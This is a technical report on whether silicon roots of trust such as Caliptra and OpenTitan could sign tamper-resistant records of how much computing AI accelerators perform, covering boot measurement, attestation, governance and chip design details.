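# Silicon roots of trust as the place for compute metering: Caliptra, OpenTitan, AMD's Secure Processor and Pluton

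## What is a silicon root of trust, and what would compute metering ask of it?

A silicon root of trust is a small security processor that checks the firmware a chip starts with, holds the chip's secret keys and signs statements about the chip's state. Firmware is the code that runs on a chip's internal controllers, beneath the operating system. Phones, laptops and servers have carried roots of trust for years, mainly to keep attackers from planting hidden code and to let customers check remotely what a machine is running. The rest of the system relies on the root of trust, and nothing beneath it can detect when it misbehaves.

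AI accelerators, the GPUs and similar processors that companies use to train and run AI models, also contain security processors of this kind. An accelerator is a system on chip (SoC), which combines processors, memory controllers and other blocks on one chip. Some researchers would also have its root of trust read the counters that track the chip's activity and sign records of how much computing the chip has done. This is called compute metering, and no vendor designed today's roots of trust to do it.

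### From power-on to a signed report

The root of trust is among the first blocks to run when the chip powers on. It starts with code in read-only memory (ROM), which the manufacturer fixes in the silicon and nobody can update later. All the code that runs after the ROM can be replaced, so the ROM has to identify the next piece of code before starting it.

One way is to check a signature. The vendor signs each firmware release with a private key, and the ROM uses the matching public key to reject anything else. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) pairs this check, known as Secure Boot, with rollback protection. The chip keeps a version number in secure memory and refuses older firmware, so an attacker cannot reinstall an old signed release with a known vulnerability. The paper also describes the usual physical attack, in which someone disturbs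 the supply voltage during the signature check so that it wrongly passes.

The other way is measured boot, which records what ran instead of deciding whether it may run. A measurement is a hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of an open-source root of trust for datacenter chips, requires each stage of firmware to fetch, authenticate and measure the next one, deposit the measurement in the root of trust, and only then start it. The order matters because a malicious stage that was already running could report a false hash for itself.

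The measurements go into a platform configuration register (PCR). Software cannot write a chosen value into a PCR. It can only extend it, which means that the hardware hashes the old value together with the new measurement and stores the result. With three stages of firmware, whose measurements are m₁, m₂ and m₃, and a register that starts at zero:

- PCR₁ = H(0 ‖ m₁)
- PCR₂ = H(PCR₁ ‖ m₂)
- PCR₃ = H(PCR₂ ‖ m₃)

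Here H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". The register's final value depends on every measurement and on their order, so one number can represent the whole sequence. Suppose that, in place of a real hash, the chip multiplies the old value by 31, adds the measurement and keeps the remainder after division by 997. Measurements of 412, 87 and 650 take the register from 0 to 412, then 895, then 479. If someone alters the second stage so that its measurement is 88, the register ends at 510. If the second and third stages load in the opposite order, it ends at 420.

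An attacker who has altered the second stage controls what happens next, and would want to extend the register with a value that takes it from 896 back to 479. In the toy version, one line of algebra gives that value, 619. For a real hash function such as SHA-384, nobody knows a practical way to find such a value, and the attacker cannot reset the register to zero without restarting the chip.

A second technique builds the measurements into the chip's keys. DICE, a standard from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, starts with a secret that is unique to each chip. The root of trust combines this secret with the hash of the first firmware stage to produce a new secret, then derives a key pair from it. The first stage combines its own secret with the hash of the second stage, and so on. Each layer signs a certificate for the next layer's public key but does not pass on its own secret.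 In CHIPS Alliance's version, the first firmware key also depends on the chip's security state, such as whether debugging is unlocked. If anyone changes the firmware, the chip gets a different key and cannot sign with the old one.

A verifier asks for a quote to learn what a remote chip is running. It picks a fresh random number, the nonce, and sends it to the chip. The root of trust signs the PCR values and the nonce together. The verifier follows the certificates back to the vendor, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the PCR values with those it has computed from known firmware releases. Without the nonce, the chip's owner could save one good quote and keep resending it.

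A quote identifies the firmware but doesn't include how much work the chip has done since it started. A meter would add that information.

### What metering is for

Regulators have used the amount of computing in a training run as a rough sign of how capable the resulting model may be. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶, until a second order revoked it in January 2025. In both cases, developers report the figures themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that neither these measures nor the UK's voluntary scheme set up an independent technical way to check the figures.

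Compute can be measured from outside the chip, but only imprecisely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) concludes that an external power meter can confine hidden computing only to a range, because the energy each operation takes can vary. Tamper-resistant counters that the chip attests to would probably narrow the range. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, look instead for signs of real work in a GPU's timing and memory behaviour. They assume that current GPUs expose little trusted telemetry and that a resourceful owner can modify or virtualise them.

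The fullest account of the on-chip alternative is *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. For compute accounting, it describes a chip with meters for clock cycles or some other sign of activity. The chip generates its own key pair, ideally in a dedicated security module, and shares the public key before any measuring begins. It then signs its measurements with the private key so that a verifier can confirm which device they came from. The same meters could support offline licensing, a stricter scheme in which a chip slows down or stops once it has done the work its licence allows.

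They leave open what to count. Their table of candidates, which they adapted from a 2024 RAND Corporation report, comes to this:

| Quantity | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Uses of the floating-point units | Matrix multiplication at high accuracy |
| Uses of the integer units | Matrix multiplication at high speed |
| Volume of memory transfers | Movement of model weights, intermediate results and training data |
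| Volume of traffic between accelerators (NVLink, for example) | Training or inference spread over several chips |
| Volume of traffic over PCIe, the link to the host computer | Saving of model checkpoints, distributed training, loading of data |
| Energy in joules | How heavily the hardware is working |
| Clock cycles | How heavily the hardware is working |

James Petrie argued in 2024 for metering clock cycles because they are easy to track, relatively hard to tamper with and a fair proxy for the operations that training uses. But a cycle count doesn't identify the kind of work. O'Gara and colleagues see value in metering several quantities at once, because an owner who falsified one count would have to keep it consistent with the others.

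Even with a perfect count, an owner can split a job among chips or cloud providers so that no single total looks large. Ansari repeats a RAND calculation in which BLOOM, an open language model whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could have been trained in 58 pieces of 10²² each. A verifier would therefore need records from every chip and a way to know that none was missing. The threshold may also become less useful over time, because developers need less computing each year to reach a given capability. They can also pass abilities from a large model to a smaller one whose own training stays under the threshold. These are reasons not to treat a total as a measure of danger, but they matter less when the parties only want to check an agreed quantity of computing.

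### How ready it is, and whether any law requires it

Ansari sorts 20 hardware-level governance mechanisms into four tiers of readiness: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. On-chip metering is in the "requires R&D" tier, meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Power monitoring and cloud billing records are currently deployable. Remote attestation, the kind of signed report described above, is near-term where it builds on existing commercial products, but requires R&D if it has to withstand a determined adversary. So the technology for signing a meter's readings is further along than the technology for counting the compute. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the mechanisms would take another four years to spread widely enough to be useful.

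No law or international agreement appears to require on-chip metering as of early December 2026. The firmest evidence is Ansari's April survey of the EU, the UK and the US federal government. International proposals were then still conceptual or in early negotiation. The survey did not cover Chinese law or US state laws, but it would be surprising if any jurisdiction required a mechanism that has no prototype.

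The closest thing to a mandate is the Chip Security Act, a US bill about where chips are, not how much they compute. It would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has yet to pass. The committee text of March 2026 allows a software, firmware, hardware or merely physical mechanism, and periodic on-site audits would qualify (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

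The bill could still help metering indirectly. One of its options is for the chip to send a signal that proves its location, and O'Gara and colleagues note that this works only if the chip holds a private key that its owner cannot read. A meter needs such a key too. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could implement them.

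### Six requirements for a meter

The vendor makes the chip, the owner runs it and has their usage measured, and the verifier checks the usage records. For the verifier to believe a record, the design has to meet six requirements.

1. The root of trust measures the metering firmware before it runs. Otherwise the owner could load a version that reports half the true figure and sign its output with a genuine key. With DICE, the signing key can exist only while the approved firmware is in place.

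2. The device key stays inside protected hardware. Anyone who extracts it can produce flawless records on another machine. O'Gara and colleagues recommend generating the key pair on the device, since a key that someone generates elsewhere and copies in has already existed outside the chip, and they would list the public half in a registry.

3. The counters reach the root of trust by a path that the owner cannot alter. Accelerators already have performance counters, registers that count events such as operations and bytes moved, but their purpose is debugging and users can reset them. A sound signature on a false number is still a false record. Ansari judges the reuse of existing counters to be the cheapest approach and the weakest against an adversary.

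4. The metering code runs continuously. Roots of trust do much of their work at boot and afterwards mostly answer requests. If the owner decides when to make the request, the owner also decides which hours go uncounted. Counters can overflow, too: a 32-bit count of clock cycles on a chip running at 1 GHz returns to zero every 4.3 seconds, so something has to read it more often than that.

5. The running total survives a reset. A PCR goes back to its starting value at every restart, and so does ordinary working memory. O'Gara and colleagues call for monotonic counters, which can only go up and keep their value without power, and warn that an owner may cut the power at a well-chosen moment to interrupt an update. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) avoids the problem by reversing the incentive. In that design the chip holds an allowance that licences top up and that starts at zero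 at each power-on, so an owner who cuts the power loses permission to compute. With a usage total, the owner who cuts the power loses evidence, and may be glad to.

6. The design isolates the meter from an owner who wants to under-report. This is the largest departure from normal practice. Chip security has mostly protected the user from outsiders, whereas here the user may be the attacker, has the hardware in hand and can take months over it. How much protection is enough depends on the setting. A cloud company that fears a scandal is a milder opponent than a state that does not mind being caught. Ansari argues that the standard against states should be evidence of tampering, in the manner of nuclear inspections, because altering thousands of chips one by one is implausibly expensive.

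Without modification, a root of trust comes closest to meeting the first two requirements. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a simple cryptographic module and secure meters might be enough, without a full protected environment for running arbitrary programs on the accelerator. Meeting the other four depends heavily on how the chip designer connects the root of trust to everything around it.

### Integrated and discrete designs, and the candidates

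An integrated root of trust is a block inside the chip it protects, while a discrete one is a separate chip on the circuit board. CHIPS Alliance prefers integration for detecting tampering, because a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass a discrete part by inserting a device on the wiring between it and the memory that holds the firmware. Counters are similar, since a reading that never leaves the chip is much harder to falsify than one that crosses a board. However, Petrie and Aarne estimate that hardware built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work to displace older chips in frontier AI development. Add-on hardware could arrive sooner but would be easier to separate from the accelerator.

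Five candidates cover most of the range.

- Caliptra is an open-source integrated root of trust that began in the Open Compute Project, an industry group for datacenter hardware, and is meant for any large chip in a cloud server.
- OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust that the non-profit lowRISC develops with Google and other partners, and it exists in both discrete and integrated forms.
- AMD's Secure Processor is a proprietary security processor inside AMD's own chips.
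- Pluton is a Microsoft design that other companies build into their processors, chiefly for Windows PCs.
- Nvidia's accelerators have their own proprietary security processors, which check firmware and sign attestation reports with keys that Nvidia fuses into each chip at manufacture.

The proposal for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees would place an auditable processor beside the accelerator to check claims about the accelerator's use. It recommends starting from Caliptra or OpenTitan because outsiders can inspect their designs.

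## What does Caliptra do inside a datacenter chip?

Caliptra is a ready-made root of trust that a chipmaker builds into a larger chip. It has its own small processor, ROM, memory and cryptographic hardware. CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group within the Linux Foundation, publishes its circuit design and firmware as open source.

Caliptra does not count computation. If a chipmaker wanted to add code to do this, the project's rules would largely determine where it could go.

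### Origin and governance

Caliptra grew out of requests that two cloud companies, Microsoft and Google, made to their suppliers. Each wanted a root of trust inside the chips it designed and bought, but in a different form. SemiAnalysis (2022), a chip industry newsletter, reported in *Caliptra – First Open-Source Silicon Going Into All Datacenter Chips* that AMD received both requests and pressed for one shared design. The three companies and Nvidia announced Caliptra that year at the Open Compute Project summit, as Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* describes. They released the code as open source on 18 October 2022, and CHIPS Alliance (2022) began hosting the project that December.

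A cloud server holds a CPU, accelerators, network cards and a management controller, and each may have a different root of trust or none at all. Caliptra was meant to fix this variety, which a project presentation at the chip conference Hot Chips (2023) called a massive drain on operations. With one design everywhere, a cloud company could check every device in the same way.

CHIPS Alliance aims to define the security functions that the main chip of "any device in a cloud platform" must have. Its introduction to Caliptra names CPUs, GPUs, TPUs and DPUs (processors that handle a server's network traffic). Caliptra is the usual candidate for metering AI accelerators mainly because its designers had GPUs and TPUs in mind from the start. Nvidia, AMD and Google, which design those chips, helped to write it. Caliptra is also open to inspection, so a verifier who had studied one release could apply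 most of that work to every vendor's chip that used it.

Anyone may contribute code, attend the project's meetings or build Caliptra into a chip. A technical committee of the four founding companies makes the major decisions. CHIPS Alliance says the committee settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote and also controls governance and the licensing of the Caliptra trademark. If each company has one vote, three of them have to agree to any major change, and any two can block it. All four design AI chips, and Microsoft and Google are also among the largest owners of them. A compute meter in the shared design would therefore need approval from companies whose own computing, or whose customers' computing, it would measure.

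### What the core leaves out

The Caliptra core is the security block itself, and the Caliptra subsystem adds a second processor and some supporting hardware. CHIPS Alliance keeps the core's scope minimal, arguing that companies will agree on a small design more easily, adopt it sooner and reuse it in more products.

The US standards agency NIST expects a device to protect its firmware, detect corruption and recover from it. Caliptra's core detects corruption in its own firmware and measures other components' firmware, but leaves updates and recovery to other parts of the chip or the circuit board. CHIPS Alliance argues that moving updates out of the core does not weaken security, because an attacker with physical access can easily prevent an update wherever the update function sits. Similarly, a compute meter cannot stop an owner from cutting the power, but it can still make false records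 hard to produce.

The core also stays out of the chip's data traffic. All its services belong to the control plane, meaning they help start a system or a task. CHIPS Alliance does not require it to encrypt or inspect data as fast as the chip moves it. A meter doesn't need that speed, since all seven of the quantities that O'Gara and colleagues list would take up only 56 bytes if recorded as 64-bit numbers. But a meter does need to observe the chip's activity, which the core was never intended to do. The Hot Chips presentation compared Caliptra to "a door that records entry into a room", without regard to the décor. A meter would have to record what happens inside the room.

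The third limit is on changes. CHIPS Alliance intends chipmakers to adopt the reference circuit design and firmware without modification. In 2022, SemiAnalysis reported that the founders would not allow proprietary forks of the firmware, and quoted AMD's Hemaprabhu Jayanna saying that Caliptra "is not a landing pad for vendor 'value adds'". Bryan Kelly, who led the hardware security architecture at Microsoft, told SemiAnalysis that he had often seen good security technology decline as managers found other things to put inside the secure boundary.

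Even so, version 2.1 of the core added L.O.C.K., a scheme for managing the encryption keys of storage drives. According to Kelly's post *Caliptra 2.1* (2025), Microsoft developed it with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. So the committee will extend the core when enough large companies want the same thing, and could in principle add a meter the same way. But managing keys is ordinary work for a root of trust, and the companies that asked for L.O.C.K. sell or buy the drives it protects. Metering would be a new kind of work and would mostly benefit outsiders.

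### Passive mode

The first generation of Caliptra worked in only one way, which CHIPS Alliance now calls passive mode. The chip keeps its own security controller, designed by the chipmaker, and Caliptra sits beside it as a block that stores measurements and signs reports. A start in passive mode goes like this:

1. The power-on circuitry starts two processors: the chipmaker's controller, which runs the chip's own ROM, and Caliptra, which runs the Caliptra ROM.
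2. Caliptra's ROM derives its first keys and signals that it is ready for firmware.
3. The chip's ROM fetches Caliptra's firmware, writes it into the mailbox and issues a load command. Caliptra's ROM checks the signatures, hashes the firmware and starts it.
4. The chip's own firmware then loads by measured boot, with Caliptra receiving each hash.
5. Caliptra's firmware signs reports of the stored hashes whenever another part of the chip requests one.

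A chipmaker may also run some of its own firmware before loading Caliptra's. Caliptra's ROM then stores the hashes of that firmware, but it has room for only eight. If the chip sends more, attestation has to stay off until the next full restart, because a report missing a hash would be misleading.

Nearly all of this goes through the mailbox, which is a 128 KiB buffer in version 2.1. To use it, another processor on the chip first reads a lock register. If the register returns zero, that processor has exclusive use of the mailbox. It writes a command number, the length of its data and the data, then sets a flag that interrupts Caliptra's processor. Caliptra's firmware reads the command, does the work, writes any result back into the mailbox and updates a status register. The other processor reads the result and releases the lock.

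Caliptra's firmware cannot use the mailbox to request a counter's value, which matters for metering. It can place a command in the mailbox and signal the chip to collect it, but CHIPS Alliance specifies that the chip can return data only in exchanges that the chip began. The firmware therefore has to wait until the chipmaker's controller sends the value. The first-generation core had no way around this, because it also could not start transfers on the chip's bus.

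Caliptra also checks very little of what it receives. The hardware enforces the order of steps for reading and writing the mailbox but does not interpret the contents. In passive mode it stores the hash that the chipmaker's controller supplies, and it would treat a count of compute the same way. Its signature would show which chip the count came from and what firmware that chip had reported loading, but the count's accuracy would depend on the controller that sent it.

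### Subsystem mode

Version 2.0 introduced the subsystem, in which Caliptra is the root of trust for the whole chip. The second processor, the manufacturer control unit (MCU), takes over the work of the chipmaker's separate controller. The MCU resets other blocks, configures the chip, applies the vendor's security policies and communicates with the rest of the server.

The MCU's ROM in fact runs slightly before Caliptra does, because something has to start the clocks and prepare the memory. What Caliptra controls is everything the MCU loads after that:

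1. The MCU's ROM sets up the hardware that Caliptra needs and releases Caliptra from reset.
2. Caliptra's hardware reads the chip's secret values from fuses, which are one-time memory. The MCU cannot read them.
3. Another component on the server board, usually the management controller, sends Caliptra's firmware to the chip. Caliptra's ROM checks it, hashes it and starts it.
4. The same component sends a manifest, which is a signed list of the firmware the chip may run and the hash of each item. Caliptra checks the signature and records the measurement.
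5. The MCU's firmware arrives next. Caliptra writes it into memory that the MCU cannot yet access, hashes it and compares the hash with the one in the manifest.
6. If they match, Caliptra sets a "go" bit, and the MCU starts the firmware.
7. The MCU fetches firmware for the chip's other controllers and submits each piece to Caliptra, which sets a go bit for each one that passes.

Caliptra's go bit is only a signal, and the chipmaker has to build the circuitry that stops a controller from running until the signal arrives. CHIPS Alliance supplies that circuitry for the MCU's own memory but only offers recommendations for the rest of the chip. An accelerator may have many small controllers, and those that manage its compute units would probably be nearest to the counters. Even in subsystem mode, the chipmaker's design determines whether an unapproved program could run on those controllers.

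| | Passive mode | Subsystem mode |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | All | 2.0 and later |
| What delivers Caliptra's firmware | The chipmaker's controller, through the mailbox | A component on the server board, through a dedicated interface |
| What approves the chip's other firmware | The chipmaker's controller; Caliptra stores the hashes | Caliptra, against a signed manifest |
| Where the vendor's own code runs | The chipmaker's controller | The MCU |
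| What signs reports | Caliptra | Caliptra |

### Where metering code would run

Metering code would differ from chip to chip, because an Nvidia GPU and a Google TPU have different counters at different addresses. CHIPS Alliance wants the Caliptra core to be the same in every chip. It says the consortium governs the core's ROM and firmware, and it provides the MCU for code specific to one chip.

The rule against modified firmware is therefore the main obstacle to putting a meter in the core. The hardware was also an obstacle until the second-generation core added an engine that can copy data across the chip's bus. The project's Apache 2.0 licence allows a company to change the core's firmware, but the committee controls the trademark, so the company would probably have to sell the result under another name. It would also lose much of the benefit of audits that cover the shared code.

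That leaves the chipmaker's own controller in passive mode and the MCU, which is better documented, in subsystem mode. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) requires the MCU to connect directly to the chip's internal network so that it can read and write other blocks' registers. Counters are registers too, but each chipmaker decides which ones the MCU can reach.

The same specification forbids cryptographic hardware in the MCU, which must use Caliptra for any security operation. This is meant to keep the MCU outside the boundary that a laboratory examines when it certifies the chip's cryptography to the US government standard, FIPS 140-3. The arrangement suits a meter quite well because a vendor could revise the metering code without reopening that certification, and a bug in the code would not expose the signing key. However, a bug could still lead Caliptra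 to sign false totals.

A vendor would not have to write the MCU's software from nothing. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* describes a development kit in the Rust programming language, with the Tock operating system underneath. Tock runs applications separately from the kernel and gives them access to hardware only through drivers. For a meter, the useful parts of the kit are these:

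- Attestation through SPDM, an industry protocol by which one device can request another's certificates and signed measurements. A verifier's request for a usage record could travel in the same way, with an extension to carry the counts.
- Interfaces for signing, hashing and key management, which pass the work to Caliptra through the mailbox.
- A certificate store, a store for small items of data, and interfaces for logging and for retrieving logs.
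- Support for the management protocols that servers already use to query their components and update their firmware.

The kit's standard drivers cover serial ports, flash memory, fuses and the mailboxes, but not performance counters. CHIPS Alliance expects chipmakers to write the applications and any drivers for features specific to their chips. A meter would consist of a driver that reads the counters and an application that keeps the total.

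A timer would start the application every second or so. The application would read the counters through the driver, subtract the previous readings and add the difference to its total. When a verifier asked for a record, the MCU would pass the total and the verifier's nonce to Caliptra for signing, then send the result over the server's management network. CHIPS Alliance warns that the cryptographic commands are not fast, since they all go through the mailbox, but one signature per request is a light load. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases*, version 2.1 shrinks the core's mailbox to 16 KiB in subsystem mode, but a usage record would still fit easily.

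Firmware updates would interrupt this routine. Caliptra can replace the MCU's firmware without restarting the whole chip, but the MCU has to reset, and no code would read the counters until the new version started. If the counters are wide enough, the next reading picks up the missed activity. But 32-bit counters can overflow within seconds, so a slow update could miss a full cycle of counts. The new firmware would also need the old total, so the application would have to save it before the reset.

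### Area, gates and energy

CHIPS Alliance expects Caliptra to take up less than 1 square millimetre of a large chip. The figure appears in the specification, in an argument that electrical noise from the rest of the chip will help to hide Caliptra's secrets. In 2022, an engineer on the project told SemiAnalysis that Caliptra's size was well under 1 square millimetre in a 7-nanometre process, but that was before the project added hardware for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

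Gate counts are more precise, and they don't depend on the manufacturing process. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, gave the conference Hot Chips a breakdown of the complete subsystem:

| Block | Gates | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Adams Bridge, the post-quantum accelerator | 521,368 | 32% |
| Elliptic-curve signature engine | 270,156 | 16% |
| MCU processor | 131,826 | 8% |
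| Caliptra core's own processor | 117,796 | 7% |
| Interfaces to the rest of the chip | 116,899 | 7% |
| Key vault | 84,576 | 5% |
| Everything else | 397,524 | 24% |
| Total | 1,640,145 | |

Cryptography and key handling account for about 62% of the logic. The MCU and its accompanying blocks, such as the fuse controller and the boot interface, total roughly 280,000 gates, so a chip that used Caliptra only in passive mode would need about 1.36 million gates. The design also has 585 KB of working memory.

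These numbers are consistent with the area estimate. If each gate counts as four transistors, the usual convention, the logic has about 6.6 million transistors. At typical densities for a 7-nanometre process, the logic and memory would fill around 0.2 square millimetres if perfectly packed. A real layout is looser, but even at four times that area it would stay below 1 square millimetre. The largest accelerator dies measure about 800 square millimetres, so Caliptra would use at most about an eighth of one percent of such a die.

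The specification does not appear to give a figure for power use, but it is probably negligible beside the hundreds of watts that a datacenter accelerator draws, because the block is tiny and does most of its work at boot. Periodic metering would keep the MCU busier, but reading a few registers every second is very little work for a processor. The larger costs of a meter would be engineering time and any new counters or wiring that the accelerator needed.

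### Which chips contain it

SemiAnalysis wrote in 2022 that Caliptra was going into every datacenter chip from Microsoft, Google, AMD and Nvidia. It expected Microsoft and Google to require Caliptra in all the compute, networking and storage-controller chips they bought, and to have it in their own chips in 2024, with AMD soon after. These were plans, and the design was still unfinished. The project released the first hardware design and ROM in August 2023, when the Hot Chips presentation described several partners as planning products.

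Caliptra's release dates limit which version a chip could contain today. The dates for versions 1.0 to 2.0 come from CHIPS Alliance's 2025 roadmap.

| Version | Date | Main additions | Modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2024 | Identity, measurement, attestation | Passive |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | Bug fixes, faster signature checks | Passive |
| 2.0 | April 2025 | MCU and subsystem, post-quantum signatures | Both |
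| 2.1 | October 2025 | Post-quantum key exchange, L.O.C.K. | Both |
| 2.2 | On the programme of an October 2026 summit | USB 2.0 as a boot interface | Both |

Chipmakers usually need well over a year to take a large chip from a finished design to volume sales, so they would have had to work unusually fast to get a chip with the 2.1 subsystem to customers by December 2026. Time is short even for 2.0, and the project now advises against hardware designs older than 2.0.2 because they are incompatible with the ROM.

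The one named product with Caliptra that is easy to document is Axiado's Trusted Control/Compute Unit, a security and management chip for server boards, not an accelerator. *Axiado Integrates Caliptra 1.0 Silicon Root of Trust into its Flagship TCU Product* describes Caliptra as an option. In practice, Caliptra runs in passive mode. Axiado's own security block, Secure Vault, handles secure boot, updates and recovery, and Caliptra measures Secure Vault's firmware before that firmware runs.

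No vendor appears to have named a shipping AI accelerator or server processor that contains Caliptra, in either mode. Kelly's 2025 post describes "broad adoption" since version 1.0 but names no chips. The statement in his Hot Chips slides about all new Azure servers in 2025 refers to the Azure Integrated HSM, a separate Microsoft chip that stores encryption keys. In August, CHIPS Alliance (2026) published a programme for that year's Open Compute Project summit, with speakers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and Nvidia. It covers version 2.2, testing methods and key distribution inside chips, but also mentions no accelerator on sale.

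Vendors rarely list a block this small on a product page, so its omission doesn't prove that Caliptra is absent. A customer could find out by reading the device's certificates. CHIPS Alliance requires the certificate that a vendor issues for each chip to carry the name "Caliptra 1.0 IDevID" (IDevID is the chip's initial identity). The name wouldn't reveal the version, because the 2.1 specification still uses it. But given the release dates, a Caliptra block in an accelerator on sale today would most likely be a 1.x version in passive mode. Any metering code on that accelerator would have to run on the vendor's own controller, and it wouldn't be open just because Caliptra is.

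## How does OpenTitan differ from Caliptra?

OpenTitan is a complete security microcontroller with its own processor, memory, timers and cryptographic hardware, and companies can run their own applications on it. The Caliptra core also has a processor, but CHIPS Alliance wants every chipmaker to run the same firmware on it, and that firmware does little besides measuring, signing and managing keys. OpenTitan would therefore suit a metering application much better.

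OpenTitan's Earl Grey design is a separate chip on the circuit board, while its Darjeeling design is a block that a chipmaker builds into a larger chip. For metering, Earl Grey has the better memory, but Darjeeling's location inside the larger chip is better.

According to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), the company began shipping devices with off-the-shelf roots of trust in 2009, and by 2014 it had decided it needed its own. Suppliers gave it little or no access to their source code, so it could not fully check the parts it depended on. Someone who has to trust a usage record from another company's chip has much the same problem. Google started OpenTitan in 2018 with lowRISC and other partners.

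CHIPS Alliance contrasts Caliptra with traditional roots of trust, which host security applications. OpenTitan is a root of trust of this traditional kind, and its partners also expect to change the design. Mark Hayter, a co-founder of the chip startup Rivos, told The Stack that his company had "tweaked" OpenTitan to fit inside Rivos's own chip. A chipmaker could add an interface for activity counters in the same way, but modifying the Caliptra core would break that project's rules.

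This freedom to adapt the design makes a verifier's work harder. If each chipmaker changes it, an audit of one chip applies to another only where the two designs match. A chipmaker must also add analog circuits, memories and some software that silicon vendors and foundries own and usually keep closed, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan*. The public files therefore never describe a whole finished chip.

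### The processor and the blocks around it

Both designs use Ibex, a small 32-bit processor with the open RISC-V instruction set. Two copies of Ibex execute the same instructions, and the chip raises an alert if their results differ. This helps against attackers who disturb the supply voltage, because a disturbance rarely corrupts both copies in the same way. Ibex can also insert dummy instructions, which makes it harder to work out a key by recording the chip's power use.

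Ibex has two privilege levels. An operating system kernel can run at the higher one and decide which memory each application at the lower one may use, so a metering application could run alongside others without access to their data. Tock, the operating system in the kit for Caliptra's MCU, also runs on OpenTitan.

The cryptographic blocks, timers and alert handler in OpenTitan's datasheet for Earl Grey also appear in Darjeeling, some of them in extended form. These would matter most to a meter:

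- **Signatures.** Caliptra has separate fixed engines for elliptic-curve and post-quantum signatures. OpenTitan has one programmable accelerator for arithmetic on very large numbers, and engineers can often support a new algorithm by writing new code for it. The standard library for Earl Grey offers RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. Its post-quantum support covers only the check on boot firmware, so a usage record from Earl Grey would not be safe against a future quantum computer.
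- **Keys.** A key manager derives keys in hardware, with support for DICE. It can send a key straight to a cryptographic block, so that software uses the key without reading it.
- **Timers.** One timer runs at a fixed frequency and can interrupt the processor at set intervals. Another stays on while the rest of the chip sleeps, and can serve as a watchdog that resets the chip if the software stops responding.
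- **Alerts.** An alert handler collects warnings from all over the chip. If software does not deal with a warning in time, the hardware takes stronger steps by itself, which can include wiping secrets and resetting the chip. A metering application would need to save its total often, because a reset clears the working memory.

Caliptra's subsystem mode narrows the difference between the projects, since chipmakers can run their own applications on its MCU. But the chipmaker's code still runs on a separate processor from the one that controls the signing keys. In OpenTitan, a single processor runs both the applications and the code that directs the keys, and the separation depends on privilege levels and the key manager. OpenTitan's design is simpler, but a serious bug in the kernel would do more damage.

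### Earl Grey as a meter

Earl Grey's processor runs at 100 MHz and most of its peripherals at 24 MHz. The chip has 1 MiB of flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, 128 KiB of working memory, and 4 KiB of retention memory that stays powered during sleep. The boot code occupies 32 KiB of ROM, and 2 KiB of one-time memory holds secrets and settings.

Earl Grey communicates with the rest of a server over the slow serial links used for board management, mainly I2C and SPI. Through its SPI port, it can act as a Trusted Platform Module, the standard security chip that holds PCRs for a PC or server. The port also has a passthrough mode, in which Earl Grey sits between a processor and the flash chip that stores the processor's firmware. These functions help check what a server boots, but they don't show how much computing an accelerator does.

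A metering application on Earl Grey would work like this:

1. The fixed-frequency timer interrupts the processor, perhaps once a second.
2. Earl Grey asks the accelerator's controller for its counts over I2C. Unlike the Caliptra core in passive mode, it can start this exchange itself.
3. The application adds the increase to its running total.
4. At intervals, it writes the total to flash.
5. When a verifier sends a nonce, Earl Grey signs the total and the nonce together.

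The I2C link is fast enough, since at its basic speed of 100 kilobits a second it takes about 5 milliseconds to send the 56 bytes that hold all seven of O'Gara and colleagues' quantities. Earl Grey also starts from its own flash and, as long as the board powers it, can keep running whatever state the accelerator is in.

The counts are the weak point because they come from firmware on the accelerator and travel over wires that the owner can reach, and Earl Grey cannot verify them. The accelerator could sign its readings, but it would then need a trustworthy root of trust of its own, and Earl Grey would add little more than storage and a clock.

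Without the accelerator's help, Earl Grey could observe only energy, by reading a power sensor on the board, and energy gives only a rough range for the amount of computing. Earl Grey has no PCIe or NVLink connection, so it could not count traffic on those links itself.

### Darjeeling as a meter

OpenTitan derived Darjeeling from Earl Grey. Its engineers kept the processor and most of the cryptography, removed connections that are of little use inside a larger chip, and added new ones.

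| | Earl Grey | Darjeeling |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Separate chip | Block inside a larger chip |
| Processor clock | 100 MHz | About 1 GHz in a recent manufacturing process |
| Flash | 1 MiB | None |
| Working memory | 128 KiB | 64 KiB, plus 1 MiB of shared memory |
| ROM | 32 KiB | 96 KiB in two parts |
| One-time memory | 2 KiB | 16 KiB |
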